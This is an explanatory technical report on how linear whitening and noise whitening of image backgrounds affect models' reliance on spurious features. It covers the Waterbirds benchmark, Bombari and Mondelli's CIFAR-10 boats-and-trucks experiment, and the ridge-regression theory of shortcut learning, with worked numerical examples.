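# Whitening Inputs to Reduce Reliance on Spurious Features

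## Spurious features, covariance and what whitening means

Whitening transforms a dataset so that it varies equally in every direction. Statisticians have long used it to prepare data for analysis. Machine learning researchers now also use it to discourage models from relying on spurious features, which are patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data but do not determine it.

Suppose a model has to tell boats from trucks. Most of the boats in its training photographs sit on blue water, so blue around the edges of a picture is good evidence of a boat. This also helps on ordinary test photographs, where boats sit on water too, but if someone pastes a truck in front of the same water, a model that depends on the blue will tend to answer "boat".

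Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use this example and divide each image into two parts. The core feature, x, is the vehicle, which determines the label g. The spurious feature, b, is the background. It is correlated with x, and through x with g, but it gives no further information about g once x is known. However, a model has to estimate the link between x and g from limited and noisy examples, so b can improve its predictions as long as boats keep appearing on water. When a model comes to use a spurious feature, many researchers call that feature a shortcut.

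Two kinds of test distinguish the case where the background helps from the case where it misleads. An in-distribution test pairs core and background as the training data did, while an out-of-distribution test pairs them independently, so that trucks appear on water as often as boats do. A model can have a low error, or loss, on the in-distribution test and a high error on the out-of-distribution test.

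Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds. Medical data also contain the second kind. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, cite pneumonia classifiers that relied on the metal tokens visible in different hospitals' chest X-rays instead of on signs of the disease.

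### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The birds in these examples come from Waterbirds, a dataset commonly used to test whether a model uses the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Each bird is labeled as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird, and the scene is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly.

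Average accuracy hides this failure. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so in a test set with the same proportions, a model could misclassify every such bird and lose little more than one percentage point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups of test images defined by bird type and background.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3%, weighting the groups by their share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but had learned little from those 56 that carried over to new ones.

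Methods designed to protect the rare groups do far better than that, usually with help such as group labels, which record each bird's background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 91.6% and 92.3% for two methods that use these labels. Large pretrained models still have the problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that match images with text, without any training on the bird task. Both had average accuracy above 70%, but their worst-group accuracy was about 51%.

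Zaazou and Thomas also offer a remedy that scores above 90% even when every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. They first train the model to represent an object the same way whatever its background, which requires a supply of cut-out objects. The perfect correlation in their training set is relevant to a disagreement about how to define spurious correlations. Ye and colleagues define them through attributes that occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious.

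Each of these remedies requires someone to know that the background is the problem. Linear whitening can be done without this knowledge, because it uses only the covariance of the inputs and no labels of any kind.

### Covariance and its eigenvalues

The variance of a measurement is its average squared difference from its mean. The covariance of two measurements is the average product of their differences from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. In an image, each pixel value is one measurement. A covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

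Suppose each image has only two background pixels. The brightness of the first has variance 4, the brightness of the second has variance 9, and their covariance is 3, so the covariance matrix is [[4, 3], [3, 9]]. If we plot each image as a point, with one axis per pixel, the points form a tilted oval cloud, because when one pixel is bright, the other tends to be bright too.

The cloud has a long axis and a short axis perpendicular to it. These are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the variance of the data along each is the corresponding covariance eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are the solutions of (4 − s)(9 − s) − 3² = 0, or s² − 13s + 27 = 0, which are about 10.4 and 2.6. The long axis points in the direction (0.42, 0.91), along which the pixels brighten together, and the short axis in the direction (0.91, −0.42), along which one brightens as the other darkens. The eigenvalues add up to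 13, the same total as the two pixel variances, so the shared brightening accounts for 80% of the variance.

Real backgrounds have thousands of pixel values instead of two, and the imbalance can be much greater. The pixels in a stretch of blue water vary together from one picture to the next. Bombari and Mondelli observe that this leaves a few directions with eigenvalues far larger than the rest. They use the background's largest eigenvalue to measure how simple the background is, and hence how easily a model learns it.

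### Linear whitening, step by step

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, define whitening as a linear transform after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix, and all its eigenvalues equal 1. For the two-pixel data the procedure has three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each pixel's mean.
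2. Rotate the data so that the eigenvectors become the new axes. The coordinates are now uncorrelated, with variances 10.4 and 2.6.
3. Divide each new coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, 3.23 for the long axis and 1.61 for the short one.

The table follows two images through these steps. If the two pixels have mean brightnesses of 50 and 60, image A, with values (52, 63), is brighter than average at both pixels. Image B, with values (52, 57), is brighter than average at the first and darker at the second. For comparison, the last row shows standardisation, which is simpler and more common.

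| Stage | Image A | Image B | Variances of the data | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | 4 and 9 | 3 |
| Rotated | (3.57, 0.54) | (−1.87, 3.08) | 10.4 and 2.6 | 0 |
| Divided: whitened | (1.11, 0.33) | (−0.58, 1.91) | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Standardised instead | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |

Both images start at the same distance from the centre, about 3.6. After whitening, image A is at a distance of 1.15 and image B is at 2. In image A both pixels brighten together, which is the common pattern, and whitening shrinks that pattern relative to the rarer contrast in image B.

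Unlike whitening, standardisation only divides each original coordinate by its own standard deviation, here 2 and 3, which leaves the correlation of 0.5 between the pixels unchanged. The covariance matrix of the standardised data still has unequal eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5, and the two images remain equally far from the centre. Standardising a set of photographs therefore does little to reduce the influence of a background whose pixels all change together.

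Rotating the data again after the three steps leaves the variances at 1 and the correlations at 0, so there are infinitely many whitening transforms for the same data. One popular choice, ZCA whitening, ends by rotating the data back to the original axes, which keeps the result as close as possible to the input. Photographs whitened this way keep their spatial and colour structure.

Linear whitening is also reversible. Multiplying by 3.23 and 1.61, undoing the rotation and adding back the means returns the original pixels exactly. This requires a covariance matrix of full rank, meaning no eigenvalue is zero. A dataset with fewer images than pixel values per image always has some zero eigenvalues. Whitening those directions would require dividing by zero, so they are usually dropped.

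### Why a reversible change can affect a model

Even if whitening loses no information, it can change what a model learns, though not in the simplest linear case. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, note that when a least-squares fit has a single best solution, its predictions are the same with or without whitening, because the weights adjust to cancel the transform. The scale of the data matters when large weights are penalized or slow to reach in training.

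A ridge penalty discourages large weights by adding to the training error λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that varies widely can change the model's output with a small weight, so using it adds less to the penalty than using a feature that varies little. Penalties of this kind can greatly reduce accuracy on rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 1 in ordinary training on Waterbirds, average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With the stronger penalty, the network could no longer fit every training image, and the images it failed to fit came disproportionately from the rare groups.

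The older reason for whitening is to speed up training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in many small steps and makes faster progress along directions with large eigenvalues. Whitening makes the eigenvalues equal, so gradient descent progresses at the same rate in every direction. Wadia and colleagues trace the advice to whiten for faster training to 1998 work by Yann LeCun and colleagues, but they warn that training can use less of the information in whitened data.

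The arithmetic for the two pixels also applies to the internal features of a trained network. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted on those features while the network stays frozen. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, whiten the features before they fit the probe.

### Two operations under one name

"Whitening" can also mean adding white noise. Bombari and Mondelli whiten the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures by adding white noise to the outer pixels and then clipping the results to the permitted range, and they find that the model relies on the backgrounds less. White noise consists of independent random values with the same variance at every pixel, so its covariance eigenvalues are all equal, and adding more of it makes the background's eigenvalues more nearly equal. This report uses "linear whitening"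 for the transform described earlier and "noise whitening" for the addition of noise.

In the two-pixel data, noise whitening with independent noise of variance 20 on each pixel raises the eigenvalues from 10.4 and 2.6 to 30.4 and 22.6, which reduces the ratio between them from four to about 1.3. Linear whitening makes the two eigenvalues exactly equal, and anyone who has kept the means and the matrix can recover every image. Noise whitening can't be reversed, because each image receives its own random values and nobody can tell afterwards what a pixel's original brightness was. Noise whitening also weakens the signal as it flattens the spectrum, so when a model relies less on a noisy background, either change could be the cause.

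## The experiment that whitened image backgrounds

Noise whitening is easy to try on photographs because it requires only a rough idea of where the background is. Bombari and Mondelli used it to test their theory's prediction that a model should rely less on a background as the background's variance becomes less concentrated in a few directions. In a summary for general readers, they give the intuition that a blue background is easier to recognize than a boat because boats come in many shapes.

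### Adding noise around the edges

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour images in ten classes. Bombari and Mondelli kept only the boats and trucks, which gave them 10,000 training images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three values between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue.

They treated the central 22 by 22 pixel square of every image as the core x and the frame around it as the background b, without tracing the outline of any vehicle. The square contains 484 of the 1,024 pixels and the frame contains the other 540, so slightly more than half of each image counts as background. With three colours per pixel, x consists of 1,452 numbers and b of 1,620.

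They then added white noise to every colour value in the frame, leaving the centre unchanged, and clamped the results to the range 0 to 1. They repeated this with noise of increasing variance, using the same level for the training and test photographs each time.

To measure how much each noise level whitened the backgrounds, they estimated the covariance matrix of the noisy training backgrounds and calculated the top-eigenvalue share, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the pattern's overall size. For example, doubling the contrast of every background would quadruple the largest eigenvalue but leave the share unchanged. The division matters because white noise, before any clamping, raises every eigenvalue, including the largest. In the earlier two-pixel example, the largest eigenvalue rose, but its share of the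 total fell from 80% to 57%.

Bombari and Mondelli plot their results for shares between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. If the untouched backgrounds have a share of 0.3, and we ignore the clamping, adding noise with twice the average variance of a background value would lower the share to 0.1. Two thirds of the variance in the frame would then be noise, but the background would still be far from white. If all 1,620 eigenvalues were equal, each would have a share of about 0.0006, so a direction with a share of 0.1 has some 160 times the average variance.

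At each noise level they fitted a ridge regression and a random-features model, both with squared-error loss and a ridge penalty of λ = 1. Ridge regression predicts the label from a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values. The random-features model has an extra layer of 20,000 units between the pixels and the output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the pixel values, using fixed random weights, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Training fits only the 20,000 weights that combine the units into a prediction. The model can therefore fit curved relationships between pixels and label, but unlike a deep network, it does not learn internal features.

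### Measuring reliance on the background

To measure how much a model relies on b, Bombari and Mondelli move vehicles to other backgrounds. Their measure of spurious reliance, C, takes four steps to compute:

1. Record the label g of each test photograph.
2. Shuffle the central squares at random among the photographs, so that each frame b now surrounds an unrelated square, x̃.
3. Run the fitted model f on each composite picture to get an output, f(x̃, b).
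4. Calculate the covariance between these outputs and the labels from step 1, which belong to the photographs that supplied the frames.

In symbols, C = Cov(f(x̃, b), g). The new square is unrelated to g, so if the output still tends to rise with g, the background must be the cause.

The table gives a made-up example with four composites, in which boats have the label +1 and trucks −1.

| Source of the frame | Label g of that photograph | Vehicle now in the centre | Model's output |
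|---|---|---|---|
| Boat photograph | +1 | Boat | 0.9 |
| Boat photograph | +1 | Truck | −0.2 |
| Truck photograph | −1 | Boat | 0.4 |
| Truck photograph | −1 | Truck | −0.7 |

The average output is 0.35 with a frame from a boat photograph and −0.15 with one from a truck photograph. Both kinds of frame surround the same mix of vehicles, so this difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the frames. When the two labels are equally common, C is half the difference, here 0.25.

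A model that ignores the background has a C of 0, but so can a model that responds to a background feature equally common around boats and trucks, such as a dark corner. The second model's outputs would change from one background to another without following g.

C also depends on the scale of the outputs. Halving every output halves C, even though each picture's output would stay on the same side of zero. Bombari and Mondelli point out that a very large ridge penalty drives C towards 0 by making all the outputs small. They kept the penalty fixed in the CIFAR-10 test, but the size of the outputs can still change as the data change, so it helps to look at the losses alongside C.

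### From C to errors on new pairings

In the out-of-distribution test, the right answer for a composite is the label of the vehicle now in its centre. Call this label g̃. The out-of-distribution loss is the average squared difference between f(x̃, b) and g̃. Bombari and Mondelli prove a lower bound on it, assuming for simplicity that the outputs and the labels each have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1:

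out-of-distribution loss ≥ 2 − 2√(1 − C²)

The loss is at least 0.09 if C is 0.3 and at least 0.4 if C is 0.6. For comparison, answering 0 to every picture would give a loss of 1. When C is small, the bound is close to C², so a little reliance on the background raises it only slightly.

The proof starts by expanding the square, which gives a loss of 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the covariance between the output and g̃. A low loss therefore requires ρ to be close to 1. But the output also has covariance C with g, which is independent of g̃, so the covariance matrix of the output, g̃ and g has determinant 1 − ρ² − C². A covariance matrix can't have a negative determinant, so ρ is at most √(1 − C²), and substituting this into the loss gives the bound. If C is 0.6, for example, ρ can be at most 0.8. Because the output has a fixed variance of 1, following the label that came with the background more closely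 limits how closely it can follow the vehicle's own label.

Ridge regression will often break the assumption about the size of the outputs, because the penalty shrinks them. In the table above, their mean square is only 0.375. Without that assumption, the out-of-distribution loss is still at least C² if the labels have variance 1, which is a slightly weaker bound. Since g̃ is independent of g, subtracting it from the output doesn't change the covariance with g. The error f(x̃, b) − g̃ therefore has covariance C with g, so its variance must be at least C². For C = 0.3 the minimum is again 0.09, and for C = 0.6 it is 0.36 instead of 0.4.

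A low C does not guarantee a low loss, since a model can ignore the background and still be bad at recognizing vehicles. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of models that choose an algorithm for a given problem, gives an exact formula that separates these two sources of error. The formula uses an averaged predictor, whose output for each core x is the model's average output over all backgrounds. The out-of-distribution loss equals the loss of this averaged predictor plus the mean squared distance between the model's actual outputs and those averages. This holds only if the background gives no information about the label beyond what the core gives, which is why the squares are shuffled.

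For the four composites, averaging the output over the frames gives 0.65 for boats and −0.45 for trucks, with a loss of 0.2125. The frame then moves each output up or down by 0.25, which adds 0.25², or 0.0625, for a total of 0.275. The background's part of the loss equals C² here because the frame's effect follows g perfectly. In general it is at least C², and it is larger when backgrounds also move the output in ways unrelated to g. Random noise in the frame can do this, so C does not capture all the loss that a background can add.

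### Results

Bombari and Mondelli found that C fell as the noise increased and the top-eigenvalue share fell. The in-distribution loss rose, meaning the models did worse on pictures that paired vehicles and backgrounds in the usual way. The out-of-distribution loss fell along with C in both ridge regression and the random-features model.

The four composites help explain why the two losses moved in opposite directions. If the boats and trucks in the table originally appeared with frames of their own kind, the model's outputs on the original pictures are 0.9 and −0.7. These give an in-distribution loss of 0.05, compared with 0.275 on the four composites. If the effect of the frames is removed and nothing else changes, the outputs become 0.65 for every boat and −0.45 for every truck. The in-distribution loss then rises to 0.2125 and the loss on the composites falls to the same value, because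 the frames had helped the model on the original pictures and misled it on half of the composites. A model retrained from scratch would do somewhat better than this, because it could give more weight to the vehicle.

The models' squared error on vehicles against unfamiliar backgrounds (the out-of-distribution loss) fell, so their judgement of those pictures improved. The fall in C alone would not show this, because C would also have fallen if the noise had merely shrunk the outputs towards zero. The rise in in-distribution loss is a disadvantage, though, for anyone who expects future pictures to resemble the training set. In the same paper, Bombari and Mondelli prove a related trade-off, in which the ridge penalty changes and the data stay the same.

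The curves show averages over ten runs, with a band of one standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, all ten runs use the same photographs, so the differences between runs come from the model and the training algorithm. The bands therefore do not show how much the results would change with another sample of boats and trucks.

The matching trends in the two models are also weaker support than they may seem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a sufficiently wide random-features model makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression with a different penalty. Their proof relies on assumptions that real photographs may not satisfy exactly, but it means that the two models are closely related, so their agreement is little evidence about other kinds of models.

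### Which change lowered the reliance?

Bombari and Mondelli used noise whitening on the backgrounds, not a linear whitening transform, so the CIFAR-10 result is not direct evidence that linearly whitening a background would lower C.

The noise flattened the spectrum but also weakened the signal, so either change could have caused the fall in C. The experimenters controlled only the variance of the noise, so the two changes occurred together at every noise level. A plot of C against the top-eigenvalue share therefore cannot separate their effects.

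The experimenters could separate these explanations by blending each frame with the frame of another randomly chosen photograph instead of adding white noise. The added frame would have the same covariance matrix as the original, apart from a scaling factor, so the top-eigenvalue share would stay the same while the connection between frame and label weakened. If C fell as much as it does with white noise, a flatter spectrum would not be needed to explain the result. Bombari and Mondelli come closer to controlling the spectrum in their experiments on artificial Gaussian data, where they set the largest eigenvalue directly.

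Clamping limits the noise, but it also reduces the contrast of the original background, and the size of the effect depends on how bright each pixel was to begin with. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to a bright background value of 0.9, about 46% of the results fall outside the permitted range and are set to 0 or 1, and the average drops to about 0.75. A dark value of 0.1 rises to about 0.25 on average. The average difference between the two therefore shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5.

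This complicates the measurement of C, because the test pictures have noisy frames too. Without clamping, noise in the test pictures would not change the C of an already fitted ridge regression, since independent noise has no covariance with the label. Any fall in C would have to come from the weights. With clamping, C can fall even if the weights stay the same, because the frames from boat and truck photographs have become more alike. Measuring each fitted model on clean composites as well would show how much of the fall came from the weights. It would also show whether a model trained with noisy backgrounds could be used on ordinary photographs.

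### The square, the classes and the models

A fixed square only roughly separates a vehicle from its surroundings. When a boat is large or off-centre, its bow may extend into the frame. The bow is part of the core feature, but any use of it counts as spurious under C. Noise over the bow also hides it, which could account for part of the rise in in-distribution loss.

Water can also lie inside the square, around a small boat. The noise leaves this water unchanged, and when the experimenters shuffle the squares, the water moves with the boat. A model could rely heavily on this water without increasing C, and the out-of-distribution test would not reveal it. C can therefore be too high or too low, because on these pictures it measures reliance on the outer frame, which only roughly matches reliance on the background. Waterbirds has less of this problem because its birds are cut out.

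Boats and trucks are also a favourable pair for such a test because their usual backgrounds differ so clearly. Cats and dogs, also among CIFAR-10's ten classes, often appear in similar places, so their backgrounds would help a model less. The experiment does not show how noise would affect a model choosing among all ten classes, where one background may go with several labels.

The noise test did not include a deep network. Bombari and Mondelli trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units on the same images of boats and trucks, but they varied the ridge penalty, not the noise. The network still relied considerably on the background when the penalty was close to zero. They also tried a version of the images in which an artificial brightness change or a glass-like blur had a correlation of 0.95 with the label. C rose slightly as the penalty increased from a low level, then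 fell. These tests confirm that small networks can rely on spurious features, but they do not show that whitening reduces this reliance.

Variance may matter for neural networks too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a test in which a network had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the correct answer for 90% of the images. The two directions with the most variance in the raw data mainly reflected colour, and the paper reports that networks readily learn such high-variance features early in training. However, a network may learn a feature early and later depend on others as well. To extend the CIFAR-10 result to deep networks, researchers would have to flatten the spectrum of the background and measure C in the fully trained network.

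## Why regularised models favour high-variance backgrounds

A high-variance background that closely tracks the label does not always mislead a model. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for ordinary linear regression with no penalty. If there are more training examples than input values, and the label g is a weighted sum of the core values x plus independent noise, the expected value of C is exactly zero. This holds no matter how large the variance of the background b is or how closely b follows x, as long as x does not completely determine b.

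The closed-form solution shows why. Let Z be a table of the training inputs, with one row per image and the core values followed by the background values. The true weights θ* are zero for every background value, so the labels are g = Zθ* + ε, where ε is the noise. Least squares gives the weights

ŵ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀg = θ* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε.

The noise averages to zero, so the fitted weights equal θ* on average, and the background weights are zero on average. For a linear model, C is the sum of each background value's fitted weight times its covariance with the label, so the expected C is also zero.

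The regression weights each input only by what it adds to the prediction beyond the other inputs, and blue water adds nothing beyond the vehicle's pixels.

Real photographs do not meet these conditions. No weighted sum of a vehicle's pixels equals exactly +1 for every boat and −1 for every truck, and the background can help reduce the remaining error, so even an unpenalized regression can rely on it. The result is useful because it isolates the effect of the penalty. Under its conditions, unpenalized regression does not use the background, so any reliance that appears after we add a penalty must come from the penalty.

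### Why anyone adds a penalty

Least-squares weights are right on average, but those from a single fit can be far off, especially in directions where the data hardly vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the size of this error. Even if a direction has no true connection with the target, their covariance in a sample of n examples is not quite zero. Least squares divides this accidental covariance by the direction's variance, so the weight is typically about σ/(σᵥ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the target and σᵥ is that of the data along the direction. With 8,000 examples and σ = 1, the weight is about 0.01 if σᵥ is 1, but about 1.1 if σᵥ is 0.01.

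One experiment tested the consequences on Llama-2-7B, a language model, by fitting linear probes that predict a person's year of birth from the model's internal activations. It then replaced the activation along the probe's direction with another person's value. If the model uses that direction, the model's prediction of the birth decade should move towards the other person's decade. With an unpenalised probe, the prediction error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With a suitable ridge penalty, it fell to 7.1, even though the penalised probe fitted the birth years less closely.

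A penalty therefore protects a model from one kind of false pattern, accidental correlations in low-variance directions. But it does this by favouring high-variance directions, which is where a simple background lies.

### How shrinkage puts weight on the background

With a ridge penalty of strength λ added to the average squared error, the best weight along each eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix is the covariance with the label along that direction divided by s + λ, where s is the eigenvalue. Without the penalty the divisor would be s, so the penalty multiplies each weight by s/(s + λ). In the two-pixel data from the first section, with eigenvalues of 10.4 and 2.6, a penalty of 10 keeps 51% of the weight along the long axis and 21% along the short one.

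This uneven shrinkage makes a model rely on a background it would otherwise ignore. For example, suppose an input has a core value x with variance 1 and a background value b with variance 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The label equals x, so the correct weights are 1 for x and 0 for b.

The eigenvectors of this covariance matrix mix x and b. The long axis, with an eigenvalue of 10.66, is mostly b plus a little x, and the short axis, with an eigenvalue of 0.34, is mostly x minus a little b. To produce the correct weights, the two axes' contributions to the weight on b must cancel, with +0.245 from the long axis and −0.245 from the short axis. A penalty of 0.5 keeps 96% of the long axis's contribution but only 40% of the short axis's. The contributions become +0.234 and −0.099, which leaves a weight of 0.135 on b.

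The weight on x has fallen from 1 to 0.44. The weight on b is smaller, but b varies over a range about three times as wide, so x and b now move the output by almost the same amount.

### The formula for C

Bombari and Mondelli extend this calculation to inputs with many dimensions and a limited number of examples. When both numbers are large, the C of a fitted ridge regression is close to

C ≈ θ*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹P_bΣθ*.

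Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole input, core and background together, and I is the identity matrix. The vector Σθ* contains the covariance of each input value with the label. P_b keeps its background entries and sets its core entries to zero. The vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ* contains the typical fitted weights. The formula multiplies each background value's weight by its covariance with the label and adds up the results, as in the unpenalized case.

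The number τ is the effective strength of the penalty. It solves the equation

λ = τ(1 − (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ)),

where n is the number of examples and the sum runs over the eigenvalues sᵢ of Σ. Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for directions whose variance is much larger than τ, so the sum counts, roughly, the directions that the model really uses. If n is far larger than this count, τ is almost equal to λ. With fewer examples τ exceeds λ, which means that scarce data have the same effect on the typical weights as a stronger penalty.

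The same equation applies when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and its relevant solution, τ, is then positive even at λ = 0. For instance, τ is 1 if all the eigenvalues equal 1 and there are twice as many dimensions as examples. Many weight vectors fit such data perfectly, and choosing the one with the smallest weights, as is usual, amounts to applying a penalty.

For the example with one core and one background value, the formula gives the following values of C. The correlation between x and b is 0.8 in every column, and only the scale of the background changes.

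| Effective penalty τ | C, background variance 0.1 | C, background variance 1 | C, background variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

C starts at zero at the top of each column, rises, and then falls as the penalty shrinks all the outputs. In each row with a positive penalty, C is larger when the background variance is larger. The background is equally informative in all three columns, because multiplying b by a constant does not change the information it carries about the label. But when b is scaled up, the model needs a smaller weight on it to get the same effect on the output, and a smaller weight incurs a smaller penalty.

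### Three limits on C

Bombari and Mondelli also derive three upper bounds on C, each identifying a condition that keeps reliance low. The bounds are easiest to read when the true weights θ* have length 1.

**The covariance between core and background.** C cannot exceed the largest covariance between a unit-length combination of core values and a unit-length combination of background values, because a ridge penalty never makes the typical weight vector longer than θ*. If core and background are uncorrelated, C is zero at every penalty.

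The fitted weights have a length of at most s_max/τ, where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of the whole input. As the penalty τ becomes very strong, C therefore falls towards zero, and so does the model's use of the core.

**The shape of the background.** This bound involves the covariance that remains in the background after we subtract the best linear prediction of it from the core:

S = Σ_bb − Σ_bx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xb.

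Σ_bb and Σ_xx are the covariance matrices of the background and the core, and the other two matrices hold the covariances between them. S is the Schur complement, which for Gaussian data is the covariance of the background given the core. If the background has variance 10 and a correlation of 0.8 with the core, as in the last column of the table, S is 10 × (1 − 0.64) = 3.6.

When the smallest eigenvalue of S is large, every background direction has plenty of variation of its own, unrelated to the core, and this makes the background a poor substitute for the core. When it is close to zero, some part of the background almost duplicates the core, and the model can exchange one for the other with little loss of fit. The bound combines this eigenvalue, S_min, with the largest eigenvalue of the background, b_max:

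C ≤ b_max √τ σ_g / (2(S_min + τ)),

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the label without its noise. In the last column of the table, at τ = 0.5, the bound is 0.86 and the true value 0.34. In the first column the bound is 0.07 and the true value 0.04. The limit is loose, then, but it moves in the right direction.

It also explains why Bombari and Mondelli pay attention to the largest eigenvalue, since a background whose variance is concentrated in a few directions can have both a very large b_max and a very small S_min. White noise adds the same amount to both and brings their ratio closer to one, which is consistent with the fall in C on CIFAR-10.

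### Gaussian data and coloured digits

Bombari and Mondelli fitted ridge regression with λ = 1 to 2,000 examples of artificial Gaussian data with 400 dimensions. They varied the largest eigenvalue of the background directly, without the noise and clamping that complicate the CIFAR-10 result, and C rose with it. Scarce data had only a small effect here because, with five times as many examples as dimensions, the equation for τ gives a value between 1 and 1.25.

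However, the covariance between core and background rose along with the largest eigenvalue in this design, and the effect of higher background variance on C depends on whether the covariance also rises. The example with one core and one background value shows this when τ = 0.5 and the background's variance rises from 1 to 10. If the correlation stays at 0.8, the covariance rises from 0.8 to 2.5, and C rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the covariance stays at 0.8 instead, the extra variance is unrelated to the core, and C falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

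Ridge regression favours a background whose large variance is shared with the label; high variance alone is not enough. Emneby and colleagues make the same point about very strong penalties, noting that as λ grows, the weights line up with the directions' covariance with the target, so a direction that varies widely but does not covary with it gets a weight of zero. The Gaussian experiment confirms that making a background that shares its variance with the label larger increases reliance on it, but does not separate the effect of the variance from that of the covariance.

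Bombari and Mondelli also used Color-MNIST, a version of a standard set of handwritten digits in which each digit's colour usually goes with its label. Regularised regression relied on the spurious feature here too. Colour is a very simple spurious feature because it changes every pixel of a pen stroke together. The pixels are not Gaussian, so this is a useful check on the theory, although the experimenters still chose the spurious feature and its strength.

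### Why large networks behave as if penalized

The same problem can arise in wide random-features models trained with no explicit penalty. These models are still equivalent to ridge regression, with an effective penalty that depends on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum.

The penalty comes from the curvature of tanh. If a unit's weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, the straight line that best fits tanh has a slope of about 0.61 and accounts for about 93% of the variance of the unit's output. The curvature accounts for the other 7%.

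Across thousands of random units, the nonlinear parts of the outputs for two different images are almost uncorrelated, while each image's nonlinear part correlates perfectly with itself. In a table of similarities between training images, as measured by the units' outputs, the nonlinearity therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. A ridge penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the model is in effect penalized even when λ is zero.

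Bombari and Mondelli obtain an effective penalty of about 0.05 for tanh and about 0.005 for a nearly linear activation function. In the worked example with a background variance of 10, increasing τ from 0.005 to 0.05 raises C from 0.01 to 0.08. Two models of the same size, fitted to the same data, can thus rely on the background to different degrees because their activation functions differ.

The equivalence covers models whose first layer stays random. Bombari and Mondelli also trained a small neural network that learned its first layer, and it still used the backgrounds of boats and trucks with almost no explicit penalty. An implicit penalty could explain this too, since the network had more than 900,000 weights and only 10,000 training images. But a photograph's label is not a linear function of the vehicle's pixels, so the background may also have helped the network predict the label.

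### Learning speed

Gradient descent leads to a similar preference. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and trains in very small steps. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares this process with ridge regression. After a training time t, the model has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the least-squares solution along a direction with eigenvalue s, whereas ridge regression fits a fraction s/(s + λ). Both fractions increase with s, and they are roughly similar when λ = 1/t.

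| Direction in the two-pixel data | Gradient descent, t = 0.1 | Ridge regression, λ = 10 | Gradient descent, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long axis (s = 10.4) | 65% | 51% | more than 99.9% |
| Short axis (s = 2.6) | 23% | 21% | 93% |

Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the true weights is never more than 1.69 times as large for gradient descent stopped at time t as for ridge regression with λ = 1/t. Their theorem does not cover spurious features, but the two methods also have similar values of C in the worked example. With a background variance of 10, C is 0.32 for gradient descent stopped at t = 2 and 0.34 for ridge regression with λ = 0.5.

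This preference fades with more training, unlike the one a fixed penalty creates. In the example, C has fallen below 0.001 by t = 20. But the fading can be slow, because a direction with a thousandth of the variance takes a thousand times as long to fit. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) starts from the same unequal speeds to study what a model has learned at intermediate times, when it has fitted some directions and barely started to fit others.

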